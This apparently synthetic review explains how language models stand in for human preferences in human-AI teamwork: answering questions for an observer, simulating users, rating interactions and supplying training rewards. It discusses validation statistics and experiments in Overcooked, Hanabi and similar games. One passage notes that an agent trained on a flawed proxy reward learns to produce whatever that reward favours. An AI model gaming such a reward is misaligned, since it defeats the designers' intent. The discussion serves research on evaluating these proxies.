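# Language models as stand-ins for human preferences in human-AI collaboration: how the proxies work and how valid they are

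## Preferences in joint work and what a language model proxy does

A preference proxy is a language model whose output stands in for a person's preference. Designers of AI systems that work alongside people need to know how a person wants the system to behave, what the person wants to work on, and which of several systems the person would rather work with. Asking enough people takes time and money, so some designers use a language model instead. This is usually a general text-generating model of the kind behind chatbots. It takes a written description of the situation and produces an answer.

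Fetch, a robot that carries objects from place to place, has to tuck its arms and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple. Someone who doesn't know this sees the robot pick up a block and then crouch for no visible reason. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023), in *Preference Proxies*, described this situation in a prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4, instructed it to imagine being the human, and asked, "Would you find such an action of the robot explicable or not?" According to GPT-4's output, the observer might not find the crouch explicable, at least at first, because it doesn't seem to help move the block, but an explanation of the robot's design could change that.

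Tucking is the correct action here, and the model has to predict how tucking looks to someone who doesn't know why it is correct. If the robot's software gets this prediction before the robot moves, it can choose another plan or offer an explanation. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) describe this arrangement as an internal critique in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*.

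### What "preference" covers

In a joint task, a person and an AI system both act, or one acts while the other supervises. This is a little wider than the usual idea of collaboration. Vats, Nizam and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Human-AI Collaboration with Large Foundation Models*, define collaboration as a partnership that coordinates complementary strengths in pursuit of a shared goal. The person watching the Fetch robot contributes nothing to moving the block, but still has preferences about how the robot does it.

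Those preferences are what a human observer expects of an agent whose goal the observer knows. Explicability is how closely the agent's behaviour matches those expectations. It is easy to confuse with legibility and predictability. A legible plan makes clear which goal the agent is pursuing, and a predictable plan makes clear which route it will take to that goal.

A person who is also doing the work has opinions about what the team should do next. Much of the research on this uses Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, simplified from a commercial video game. Two players share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area, and each delivery earns every player 20 points. At each step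 a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them. There are five standard layouts. In one the kitchen is so cramped that the players keep colliding; in another a counter divides the room so that neither player can deliver a soup alone. Because the payoff is shared, an agent that misreads its partner's intentions costs both of them points. (Scores don't always compare across studies, since researchers alter the rules: some versions pay one point per dish and run for longer.)

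*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an Overcooked example of a sub-task preference. The kitchen stocks onions and tomatoes, but tomato soup takes many extra moves, so an agent trained only for points learns to make onion soup. A human player may dislike onions and fetch tomatoes instead. The points-trained agent ignored this and added onions to the pot, and the resulting mixed soups were worth nothing. People can also have preferences about who does which sub-task, but Verma and colleagues left these out of their 2023 study because they found them too specific to the individual.

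In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) had people play a 45-second round of Overcooked with one AI partner, then a round on the same layout with another, and asked which they preferred. The answer is a stated preference, which is what a person says they prefer by choosing, ranking or rating. In one experiment in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) asked participants whether they wanted to play the next round with the same agent or alone. This choice is a revealed preference because it determined how they played that round.

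Ratings collected after the work give information that a choice between partners leaves out, since someone who picks partner A over partner B may have disliked both. In an experiment in *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), people played a target-catching game with two AI agents and rated each on seven-point scales for statements such as "The bot was fun to play with" before saying which they preferred.

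Preferences differ from the task score, an objective measure of how well the work went. Mayer and colleagues built one agent that ignored the human's intentions. When targets were scarce, teams with this agent scored highest, but people chose it in only 20% of its pairings. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found something similar in customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, they recruited 451 people to act as customers in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles airline and retail requests and passes if the database ends up in the right state. Whether the agent passed was largely unrelated to how good people thought the interaction had been. A model that predicts task scores perfectly could therefore still predict preferences poorly.

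### Four uses of a proxy

The cost of careful studies creates pressure to replace human participants. McKee and colleagues' first experiment, which compared four agents, took 101 people about 22 minutes each. At an average of $9.93 per person, pay alone came to roughly $1,000. Changing one of the agents would mean spending much of that again.

The Fetch case is an example of *answering a preference question*. The input describes the task, what the person knows and the proposed action, and ends with a question. The output is a yes or no, a choice, or a list of sub-tasks. A planner can make such a query for every plan it considers without interrupting anyone or needing a person next to the robot. Verma and colleagues also point out that some consequences of a robot's actions are irreversible, so a wrong answer can do far more harm here than in a chat window.

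In *playing the person*, the model takes the human's side of the interaction. It may write the human's turns in a conversation, which makes it a simulated user, or pick the human player's next move in a game. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) use a simulated user to train an assistant for long conversations. The simulator receives the conversation so far and a goal that the assistant can't see. Formally, it maps a history $t$ to a probability distribution $P(u \mid t)$ over the user's next message $u$, and each run draws one message from it. Their training method needs several possible continuations of the same conversation, which they call "costly and impractical" to collect from people. A simulator can also continue the same conversation as often as required, while a person who has continued it once can't do so again as if the first time hadn't happened.

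Researchers used stand-in players before they used language models for this purpose. Carroll and colleagues trained a simple model to imitate human Overcooked play, using about 16 recorded games per layout, and tested their agents with it before testing them with people. Agents trained with a model of human play did better than agents trained only with other agents. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly.

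*Rating the interaction* comes after all or part of the work. A model rater receives instructions plus either a finished interaction to score or two candidates to compare. One widely used prompt, reproduced in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), contains a user's question and two assistants' answers. The rater returns one letter if the first answer is better, another if the second is, and a third for a tie. The prompt also includes instructions to ignore the order and length of the answers, which suggests that its designers expected these to bias the verdict. The main attraction of model raters is that human preference data is expensive. Another is that a researcher who changes the rating criteria can rerun the rater on all the old transcripts, whereas a human panel would have to be reconvened.

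Zhou and colleagues note that benchmarks often use the same model to play the customer and then grade the service. They score the two roles separately because a simulator can resemble people in one but not the other.

The last use is *supplying a training reward*, the number that a learning agent tries to increase. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of prompting a language model to act as a proxy reward function. Their prompt has four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective (in words or as a few examples), an account of what the agent just did, and a question about whether that satisfies the objective. A small program converts the answer into 1 or 0, and the agent adjusts its behaviour in response. One user objective was a "versatile" negotiating style, which is easy to show with examples but very hard to write as a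 formula. Training also needs far more judgements than a person would sit through. Even their simplest game, a single decision about whether to accept a split of some money, took 10,000 training steps, and they reduced the number of model queries by saving and reusing answers.

The proxy need not supply the whole reward. In CollabLLM a conversation earns approximately

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}$$

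where $R_{\text{task}}$ measures success at the user's goal, the middle term penalises length (a token is a short chunk of text, and $\lambda$ sets how severe the penalty is), and $R_{\text{judge}}$ is a model rater's score between 0 and 1 for qualities such as engagement. Mistakes matter more in this use than in the others. A designer can discount a rating that looks wrong, but an agent trained on a wrong reward learns to produce whatever the reward favours.

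### What it would mean for a proxy to be valid

The most common check is to show the same plans or transcripts to people and to the model, then compare their answers. The choice of cases matters a good deal, because a check limited to effects found in people will miss effects that appear only in the model. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments with language models in place of participants. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects reported in the original studies, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

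A more demanding check is whether the proxy predicts what people later choose. In McKee and colleagues' experiment, participants' ratings of an agent's warmth and competence predicted better than the score whether they would play with it again. One could test a model's ratings the same way, by asking whether they predict which participants will make that choice.

A proxy can agree closely with the human side of a comparison even when that side is a poor measure of preference. In the Fetch case, the "correct" answer came from earlier research on what an observer would expect, rather than from a poll of observers. *ICPL* (2024), which presents a method for learning from preferences with a language model, uses a hand-written task reward in place of human preference in one set of experiments. This is standard practice in that field and makes for clean comparisons, but a formula always ranks two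 options and its rankings are never circular, whereas people sometimes can't rank two options, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Real people's answers can also be poor measures. McKee and colleagues point out that participants may give the answer they think the experimenter wants, and Verma and colleagues that preferences shift over time and that people don't always know their own.

### Measuring agreement

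For yes-or-no questions and choices between two options, the obvious statistic is *raw agreement*, the share of cases in which the proxy and the person give the same answer. It should be compared with a baseline, because random guessing matches people's answers half the time on two-way choices. If observers find nine in ten robot plans sensible, a proxy that always outputs "yes" scores 90% but can't identify the plans they reject.

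*Rank correlation* compares orderings. Replace each set of ratings by ranks, let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, and, if there are no ties among the $n$ items, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

*Mean absolute error* is the average of $|p_i - h_i|$, where $p_i$ is the proxy's rating and $h_i$ is the person's. Zhou and colleagues first rescale all ratings to run from 0 to 1, so a one-point difference on a five-point scale counts as 0.25.

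These measures can disagree completely. Suppose people rate three assistants 2, 3 and 4, and the proxy rates them 3, 4 and 5. The rank correlation is 1 because the order is the same. The mean absolute error is also 1 because every proxy rating is one point too high. Raw agreement is zero because no assistant gets the same rating from both. This proxy is as good as asking people for picking the best assistant, but not for deciding which assistants are fit to release. With a pass mark of 4, people would pass one assistant and the proxy would pass two. A proxy can also have a low error but get the order wrong. If people's average ratings are 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 and the proxy's are 3.2, 3.1 and 3.0, the mean absolute error is only 0.13, but the order is reversed.

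A constant offset like the one in the first example is fairly easy to remove given enough human answers to estimate it, which is the idea behind statistical correction. Detecting the offset requires the average of $p_i - h_i$ as well as the mean absolute error, which discards the sign.

People disagree with one another, so no proxy can agree perfectly with all of them. Proxies are usually judged against the *human-human ceiling*, which is how well people agree among themselves on the same cases. To measure it, Zhou and colleagues collected three independent batches of human data on the same 165 tasks. On their composite index, where 100 would be a perfect match with human behaviour and ratings, people score 92.7 when compared with other people. Three people per task is enough for an overall figure but gives only a rough idea of agreement on any single task. Zhou and colleagues deliberately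 accepted this in order to cover more tasks.

Researchers can also compare a simulation's accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers. Hullman and colleagues report a study that simulated 1,000 individuals from long interviews, then had those individuals answer the same survey twice, two weeks apart. The simulations reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

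Calling the rate of agreement between people a "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because a proxy can exceed it. Suppose that in every pairing 70% of people prefer partner A. Two people picked at random agree 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), while a proxy that always outputs A agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. The proxy scores higher because it always reports the majority view, but it is wrong about the other 30% of people.

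## What people prefer in an AI partner

In Mayer and colleagues' target-catching game, a person and an AI agent each steer an avatar around a circular area while targets drift across it. The person clicks on a target and the avatar heads for the best interception point, so skill lies mainly in choosing which target to chase. Each target is worth up to 15 points and disappears when either player catches it. Coloured markers show which target each player is after, and the screen displays the individual and team scores. Few people chose the agent that ignored the human, and comparing it with the study's four other agents helps explain why.

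### Agents that give way

All five agents in the study used the same planner, which searches for the best sequence of up to three targets. Mayer and colleagues varied what information the planner received about the human and how it chose among the targets.

| Agent | Behaviour | Chosen, up to 5 targets on screen | Chosen, up to 15 targets on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans without knowing which target the human is after | 20% | 23% |
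| Omit | Leaves alone any target the human is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but also keeps to the half of the area the human isn't in | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses between targets for about as long as the human does | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

The percentages are the share of pairings in which people chose that agent. Each of the 287 participants worked with two of the five agents. After three minutes with each, they rated both, chose one and wrote down why. They then repeated this with the same two agents but a different number of targets. The agents had new colours in the second round so that people would judge them afresh.

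When targets were scarce, teams with Omit, the agent that gave way, scored only slightly less than teams with Ignorant, and 82% of the people who worked with both agents preferred Omit. When targets were plentiful, teams with Omit scored slightly more, though that difference could easily be due to chance. One participant wrote that the agent they preferred "felt less like competition and more like a fellow teammate".

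People's opinion of Bottom-Feeder, an agent that goes after low-value targets, depended on how many targets there were. When targets were scarce, people liked that it left the valuable ones to them. When targets were plentiful, going after low-value ones was plainly bad play. People then rated Bottom-Feeder the least competent of the five agents, and 84% preferred Omit to it. Even so, 71% preferred it to Ignorant. On the whole, people preferred a partner that played badly to one that got in their way.

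To find out what drove these choices, Mayer and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds of choosing agent X over agent Y depend on the differences between the two:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{choose } X)}{P(\text{choose } Y)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1(X_1 - Y_1) + \dots + \beta_n(X_n - Y_n)$$

Here $X_i$ and $Y_i$ are the agents' values on some feature $i$, such as points scored, and $\beta_i$ is the weight of that feature. The constant $\beta_0$ accounts for any tendency to choose whichever agent came first. People avoided agents whose scores were far from their own, especially those ahead of them. When targets were scarce, they also avoided agents that caught a target the person was already chasing.

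The model correctly predicted 62% of the choices that Mayer and colleagues held back for testing when it used only features of the game record. Guessing would get about 50%. It predicted 81% to 84% when it used the participants' own ratings, but these figures are somewhat inflated because people gave the ratings immediately before they chose. A language model used as a proxy should beat 62% when given the record of this game, because otherwise a simple formula would predict the choices as well.

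Mayer and colleagues conclude that neither player's score drove preferences, but their statistics don't support a conclusion that strong. They use Bayes factors, which measure how far the data favour an effect over no effect. They count a value above 3 as moderate evidence for an effect and a value below 1/3 as moderate evidence against one. The factors for the two scores lay between 0.77 and 1.43, so the data give little evidence either way. The model also included the gap between the scores as a predictor, so it can't cleanly separate the effect of the gap from the effects of the scores. The comparison of Ignorant with Omit is more convincing, because it shows a large preference despite almost no difference in team score.

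Participants also had little reason to put up with an annoying partner for the sake of points. They received $5 for taking part, and Mayer and colleagues mention no bonus for scoring well.

### Hanabi, where points earned money

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards. They try to play cards in the right order using limited hints from their partners, and the team scores between 0 and 25. Since players can communicate only through hints and moves, they have little to judge a partner by except how it plays.

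According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), rule-based Hanabi agents had fallen slightly behind the best learned agents in performance, but the people who played with them still regarded them as better teammates. The rule-based agents followed conventions that their programmers had taken from human play. Most learned agents were instead trained through self-play, in which an agent plays huge numbers of games with copies of itself. This may explain the preference, because the copies can settle on an arbitrary code that a human partner has no way of knowing. For example, a hint about red cards might mean "discard your oldest card".

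*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) found that people don't simply prefer rule-based agents to learned ones. In the study, 241 people each played four games with one agent and four with another, drawn from a pool of eight. Some of the highest teamwork ratings went to agents trained with off-belief learning, which starts from play that relies only on the cards and hints and uses no private conventions. Two other learned agents were the best at working with unfamiliar AI agents, but people gave them low ratings.

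Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, had 94 students play Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent, and told them only after the games whether a partner was human. They expected students to rate the person highest, the rule-based agent second and the learned agent last. They put the learned agent last because it had trained only with the rule-based agent, and agents trained with a single partner tend to play worse with anyone else. This reason concerns the agent's training, so it is compatible with the success of off-belief learning.

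Siu and colleagues paid participants $5 plus a dollar for each point of their average score, so participants had a direct reason to like a high-scoring partner. Even so, the score predicted teamwork ratings poorly. The correlation was 0.35, which means the score accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings. When the researchers excluded an agent that moves at random, the correlation fell to 0.20 and the share to 4%.

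The study also looked for a better way to predict how people will rate an agent, using measures of its behaviour that need no human players. None of the measures predicted the ratings very well. The strongest, which captures how closely an agent's moves and its partner's depend on each other, had a correlation of about 0.5 with the ratings, or 0.33 without the random agent. These measures describe the agents themselves, and there were only eight agents, so a different measure might well be strongest in another selection of agents.

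An interface button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable" gives more direct evidence of what bothered people. In 43% of the cases where people pressed it after the AI played a card, the AI already had enough information to recognise that the card was unplayable. Such plays made up only about 1% of moves in games between AI agents. A few blunders can apparently affect how people judge a whole game, but they don't show up in an average score. Siu and colleagues point out that a sound long-term move can also look like a blunder to a partner who doesn't see the plan, and the same problem arises when the Fetch robot tucks its arms.

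### Control over the partner

Overcooked has produced results of both kinds. In McDonald and Gonzalez's first experiment, 59 people compared an agent trained by self-play with one trained by a method called Behavior Shaping, which adds rewards for particular behaviours to the game's own reward $R$:

$$r' = R + \sum_k \psi_k(s, a \mid \omega_k)$$

The term $\psi_k$ adds the weight $\omega_k$ to the agent's reward whenever its action $a$ in situation $s$ is an instance of behaviour $k$. The behaviours are putting an onion in the pot, plating a soup and delivering it. Training draws each $\omega_k$ at random at the start of every game, so the agent gets used to partners with many different habits. It also learns to behave differently for different weights, so a user can later set them by hand. A weight of −1 discourages a behaviour, 1 encourages it and 0 is neutral.

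In the first experiment, McDonald and Gonzalez set all the weights to 0 and hid them. The results appear below, next to the settings people chose when they had the controls in a second experiment.

| Kitchen | Score with Behavior Shaping, compared with self-play | Did people prefer Behavior Shaping? | Settings people favoured in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Higher | Yes | Encourage one behaviour, discourage the other |
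| Coordination Ring | Higher | Yes | Encourage one behaviour, discourage the other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Higher | Yes | Encourage one behaviour, discourage the other |
| Counter Circuit | Higher | Yes | Split between two lower-scoring combinations |
| Forced Coordination | No improvement | No | Encourage everything |

People's preferences followed the score in all five kitchens. In Forced Coordination, the kitchen with a counter between the players, a single chef does everything that the extra rewards cover. Varying those rewards therefore added little variety to the training, and people had no reason to prefer the resulting partner.

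In the second experiment, 116 people each played with three versions of the Behavior Shaping agent. In one version they could adjust two settings, one for onions and one for plating and delivery. In another the settings were fixed but visible, and in the last they were fixed and hidden. After three rounds with each version, people picked one for a final round, knowing that every dish earned them a bonus. Most chose the adjustable version, and this preference held after McDonald and Gonzalez allowed for differences in score.

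On a 21-step scale, people rated the adjustable agent 1.55 steps more effective and 1.39 steps more enjoyable than the hidden-settings agent at the same score. One more dish delivered added about 1.25 steps to either rating, so control mattered slightly more than one extra dish.

Predictability doesn't seem to account for this. People rated the agent 1.76 steps more predictable when its fixed settings were displayed, but the display had no clear effect on how effective or enjoyable they found it. They did mind when the agent departed from its settings, and they minded more when they had chosen the settings themselves.

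McDonald and Gonzalez interpret the settings people chose as showing a preference for predictability. In three of the kitchens, people most often chose to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, even though different settings scored as well or better. An agent that concentrates on one job is easier to anticipate. But people may simply have wanted to do the other job themselves, and after a few short rounds they could hardly have known which settings scored best.

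### A partner that won on both counts

Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, found that people's preferences closely matched the game scores. Their game, Burrito, resembles Overcooked but has more steps. Players chop, grill, boil, assemble and serve food, wash plates and put out fires. Each player sees only a seven-by-seven-square window, so the partner is often out of sight. Sixty-six people played for two minutes with each of three unnamed agents and then ranked them.

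| Agent | Average score | Ranked first by | Overall rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | 476.0 | 72.7% | 5.27 |
| GOAT | 370.4 | 12.1% | 3.18 |
| GAMMA | 355.7 | 15.2% | 3.45 |

PIP is Yang and colleagues' own agent. When its partner is out of view, it keeps estimating where the partner is and what the partner is likely to do next. PIP came first in all six survey categories, including predictability and adaptability.

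GOAT and GAMMA rank in opposite orders on score and preference. This reversal may be due to chance, because the scores are only 15 points apart with standard errors of nearly 20 each, and Yang and colleagues didn't test the difference. Still, it suggests that a small lead in score isn't enough to make people prefer a partner.

The game showed players their score during play, so PIP's high score may have helped its ratings. But PIP also took the most account of its partner, which partly explains why it scored well. In tests with simulated partners in one kitchen, adding the estimates of the partner's position and behaviour raised the reward from 181.6 to 249.0. Participants who ranked PIP first may therefore have done so because of the score or because it kept out of their way.

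### Why they agree in some games and part in others

The size of the skill gap explains some of this. PIP outscored both rivals by more than 25%, a gap large enough to make it easy to tell a good partner from a poor one. The drop in the Hanabi correlation is consistent with this, since the score was more informative when the pool included an obviously very weak agent. Ignorant and Omit had nearly the same team score, so people could choose between them on other grounds.

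The games also differ in whether the AI's gain is the human's loss. In the target game, every target the AI catches is one the human can't have, and an agent can raise the team's total by taking over. The evidence that people avoided agents that stole targets was strong only when targets were scarce and a theft hurt more. In Overcooked and Burrito, the players share the credit for every dish, so a dish delivered by the AI probably takes little away from the person. The target game also shows each player's score separately, so people could see how far behind they were.

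McDonald and Gonzalez's second experiment shows that control can matter even when the score is held constant. Their first experiment couldn't have detected this because neither partner offered any control. The effect of predictability is less clear. It coincided with a high score in Burrito, while in Overcooked it made little difference unless the person was also in charge.

None of these experiments varied an agent's skill and its consideration for the human independently, so the explanations remain provisional. All of them also used games in which losing a point had little consequence for participants. A dispatcher or a surgeon might well accept a disagreeable partner that made fewer mistakes.

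A proxy that predicted task scores perfectly, and always predicted that people would prefer the higher-scoring partner, would match the first choice of 73% of participants in Yang and colleagues' study. A researcher might reasonably report it as a good model of human preference. But in the target game with few targets, it would pick Ignorant in every pairing that included it, and people would agree 20% of the time, which is worse than chance. To test whether a proxy predicts preference and not just the score, researchers need a validation sample (cases with both the proxy's answer and a real person's) that includes pairs like Ignorant and Omit, which have nearly the same score but which people can easily tell apart.

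## Asking a language model to answer for the person

The idea of a preference proxy for joint tasks goes back to a short paper by Verma and colleagues at a 2023 machine-learning workshop. Researchers had already used language models to translate a person's instructions into a form a robot's software can use, and to choose the robot's next move. Verma and colleagues proposed that the robot's software could also send the model a question meant for the person. They tried this with eight OpenAI models, from small early ones such as text-ada-001 up to GPT-4. Newer models have replaced all eight, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The questions and the marking are still useful to study because anyone who tests a newer model has to solve the same problems.

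### Three robots and their observers

In each of the three explicability scenarios, a person watches a robot but lacks some information. The prompt includes that information along with everything the person knows, and instructs the model to imagine being that person.

In the Rover scenario, a vehicle moves around a three-by-three grid while its manager watches from above. The manager knows what the rover can do but not how its software plans. The rover has to put a box in a storage area and inspect two particular cells, which it must search for because it isn't given their locations. After loading a box in cell 4, it drives to cell 1 and straight back before carrying on. Verma and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether the manager would find this detour explicable. As they expected, it answered no, because the two moves didn't seem to contribute to the task.

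The Fetch scenario, in which a robot tucks its arms before driving, works the same way. The observer is a lay person who knows only roughly what each of the robot's actions does. GPT-4's answer again matched the expected one.

In the search-and-rescue scenario, a commander views a building from above. It contains two medkits. Medkit 1 is heavy and near the commander, while medkit 2 is light and across the hall, near the triage point where casualties will be assessed. The commander can't see the kits' weights from above and has no other information about them. Asked which kit the commander would carry to the triage point, GPT-4 chose medkit 2. The expected answer was medkit 1, because it was nearer to the commander.

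| Model | Rover | Fetch | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| text-babbage-001 | No response | No response | Wrong |
| text-curie-001 | No response | Wrong | Right, with correct reasoning |
| text-davinci-001 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| text-davinci-002 | Right, with correct reasoning | Wrong | Right |
| text-davinci-003 | Wrong | Right, with correct reasoning | Right |
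| gpt-3.5-turbo | Right, with correct reasoning | Right, with correct reasoning | Right |
| GPT-4 | Right, with correct reasoning | Right, with correct reasoning | Wrong |

Verma and colleagues conclude that the newer models do better, but the answers alone are weak evidence for this. The eight models were right 12 times out of 24, which is no better than guessing. Only gpt-3.5-turbo was right on all three scenarios, which a model that guessed would do one time in eight. The expected answer for both Rover and Fetch is "not explicable", so a model that always gave that answer would get both right. None of the scenarios has a robot doing something the observer would find perfectly sensible.

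The reasoning is better evidence, since both of the newest models gave correct reasons for Rover and Fetch. But the Fetch prompt nearly supplies the reason with its remark that the need to tuck is "not obvious to a human navigating it". In the Rover prompt, the detour is meant to make sense to the rover because it is looking for the cells it must inspect, but the plan never has it inspect cell 1. The detour therefore looks pointless even to someone who knows all about the search, so a model can reach the expected answer without considering what the manager doesn't know.

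The expected answers came from earlier papers on robot planning. The Rover scenario is from Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*. They suppose that an observer explains each action by labelling it with a task it seems to serve, such as collecting a box or making an observation. An action that gets no label is inexplicable. The explicability of a plan with $N$ actions is the share that get a label:

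$$F = \frac{\text{number of actions with at least one label}}{N}$$

They illustrate this with an imagined observer, who can explain the trip to cell 1 as a step towards making an observation but can't explain the return to cell 4. Verma and colleagues' question covers both moves at once. A model that accepted the first and rejected the second would be closer to the source than GPT-4 was, but it's unclear how Verma and colleagues would have marked it. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how much of the plan is unexplained. If the return is the only unexplained step in the prompt's 11-action plan, the plan scores 10/11, or 0.91.

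The Fetch scenario comes from *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), where it is a motivating example and the human's expectation is an assumption.

### Knowledge that the person doesn't have

GPT-4's output justified picking medkit 2 as "closer to the triage location and lighter", but the commander cannot know that it is lighter. The prompt included the weight as part of its full description of the scene, and GPT-4 used it in an answer that was meant to be the commander's. This is a serious problem for a preference proxy, since a proxy is most useful when the robot has information that the person lacks. A robot that relied on GPT-4's answer might leave medkit 2 for the commander and take the one that the commander was about to pick up.

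The example is ambiguous, though, because the other reason, that medkit 2 is closer to the triage point, is visible from above and sensible. Suppose the commander, medkit 1, medkit 2 and the triage point lie along one corridor in that order. The commander has to walk the whole corridor either way, but would carry medkit 2 only for the last stretch. Someone who knew nothing about the weights might well choose it. Verma and colleagues assumed that the commander would want the nearest kit and didn't check this with people. The weight shouldn't have appeared in the answer, but one can't tell from a single reply whether it changed the choice.

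There is a simple way to find out, which Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, applied to 480 short scenes. A language model speaks as a character who can't perceive everything in the prompt. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that someone has hidden a mirror in the warehouse, and a companion asks the character, who doesn't know Spanish, what they said. Each scene has a twin that is identical except for the hidden fact, so the twin has a different object in a different place. The measure is

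$$D = P(\text{reply uses this scene's fact}) - P(\text{reply uses the twin's fact})$$

A reply that guesses "warehouse" counts for one version and against the other, so guesses cancel out. If $D$ is 100 percentage points, every reply uses the hidden fact. The equivalent test for the medkits would be to swap the weights, keep everything else the same and see whether the answer changes.

Zhang tested 11 fairly small open-weight models. $D$ was 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. The models mostly answered correctly when asked directly what the character could perceive. For the foreign-language scenes, ten of the 11 gave the correct answer, that the character couldn't understand, at least 87% of the time, and the leak was just as large in the cases they got right. So a model that can correctly state what a person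 doesn't know may still use that knowledge when answering for them.

The leak also affected choices, which makes it more relevant to the medkits. When four of the models chose where a character would search, changing the hidden fact shifted the choice by 49 to 63 points.

The leading proprietary models did far better. In the main tests, $D$ was at most 1 point for GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, and at most 9 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose $D$ was 26 points when the prompt only listed the languages the character knew. A higher reasoning setting reduced this to 3. GPT-4's mistake is not typical of today's best models, but a designer still can't assume that it is gone, because a different prompt format raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's $D$ from 0 to 21 points.

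One possible remedy is to spell out what the person doesn't know. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) instructs a model to work out what a character does and doesn't know before it reasons toward an answer. The paper tests this on false-belief questions, in which a character has missed an event and so is wrong about, say, where an object is. On one set, accuracy rose from 41% to 86% for GPT-3.5 and from 89% to 97% for GPT-4o. Both are old models, and GPT-4o had little room to improve.

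Jeon and Lee offer this as an alternative to having the model first delete whatever the character doesn't know, which can remove the wrong things. Zhang likewise found that models that filtered their own input also dropped much of what the character was allowed to know. But Zhang's results also suggest that an explicit statement isn't always enough. A sentence saying that the character didn't speak the language cut the leak by 33 points on average, but six of the 11 models still leaked between 39 and 69 points. When ordinary software did the filtering instead, using a record of what each character could perceive, the average leak fell from 61 points to zero, and the models went on using permitted information as before. The software replaced each hidden event with whatever the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away."

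For the medkits, this would mean leaving the weights out of the prompt, which is easy because they aren't visible from above. The Fetch robot is harder because its designer would have to know how much a particular observer understands about robots. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using language models to reconcile the robot's understanding of the task with the person's, so that each can fill gaps in the other. It outlines an experiment with human participants but doesn't report one.

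### Sub-tasks in Overcooked

Verma and colleagues also instructed the eight models to imagine being a human player in Overcooked and to list seven reasonable sub-tasks for the team. One prompt described the game in general. Three others added a description of a particular kitchen:

- In Asymmetric Advantages, both players have everything they need, but the plates and serving area are closer to one player and the onions are closer to the other.
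- In Forced Coordination, the player on the left has to pass onions and plates over a counter to the player on the right, who cooks and serves.
- In Counter Circuit, it is quicker to pass onions across the middle of the kitchen than to carry them around.

The researchers counted how many of the seven items on each model's list matched a seven-item expert list. For the general game, they also counted how many matched something at least one participant in their user study had written.

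| Model | Asymmetric Advantages | Forced Coordination | Counter Circuit | General game | General game, compared with participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| text-babbage-001 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| text-curie-001 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| text-davinci-001 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| text-davinci-002 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
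| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4 did best on the general game but no better than the older text-davinci-002 on the individual kitchens. Verma and colleagues suspect that it couldn't plan well enough to handle the details of a layout. GPT-4's list for the Forced Coordination kitchen supports this. The onions are on the left with the human, but in the list the partner on the right fetches them and puts them on the counter, and the human then picks them up and hands them back.

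The Asymmetric Advantages list makes more sense. The partner, who is closer to the onions, supplies them, and the human, who is closer to the plates and the serving area, cooks and serves. Some people would probably be happy to play that way, but the list matched only three items on the expert list. One likely reason is that most of its entries describe what both players do at the same time, while the expert list consists of single actions such as picking up a dish. The Asymmetric Advantages entries also specify who does what, which is the kind of preference the study set out to exclude.

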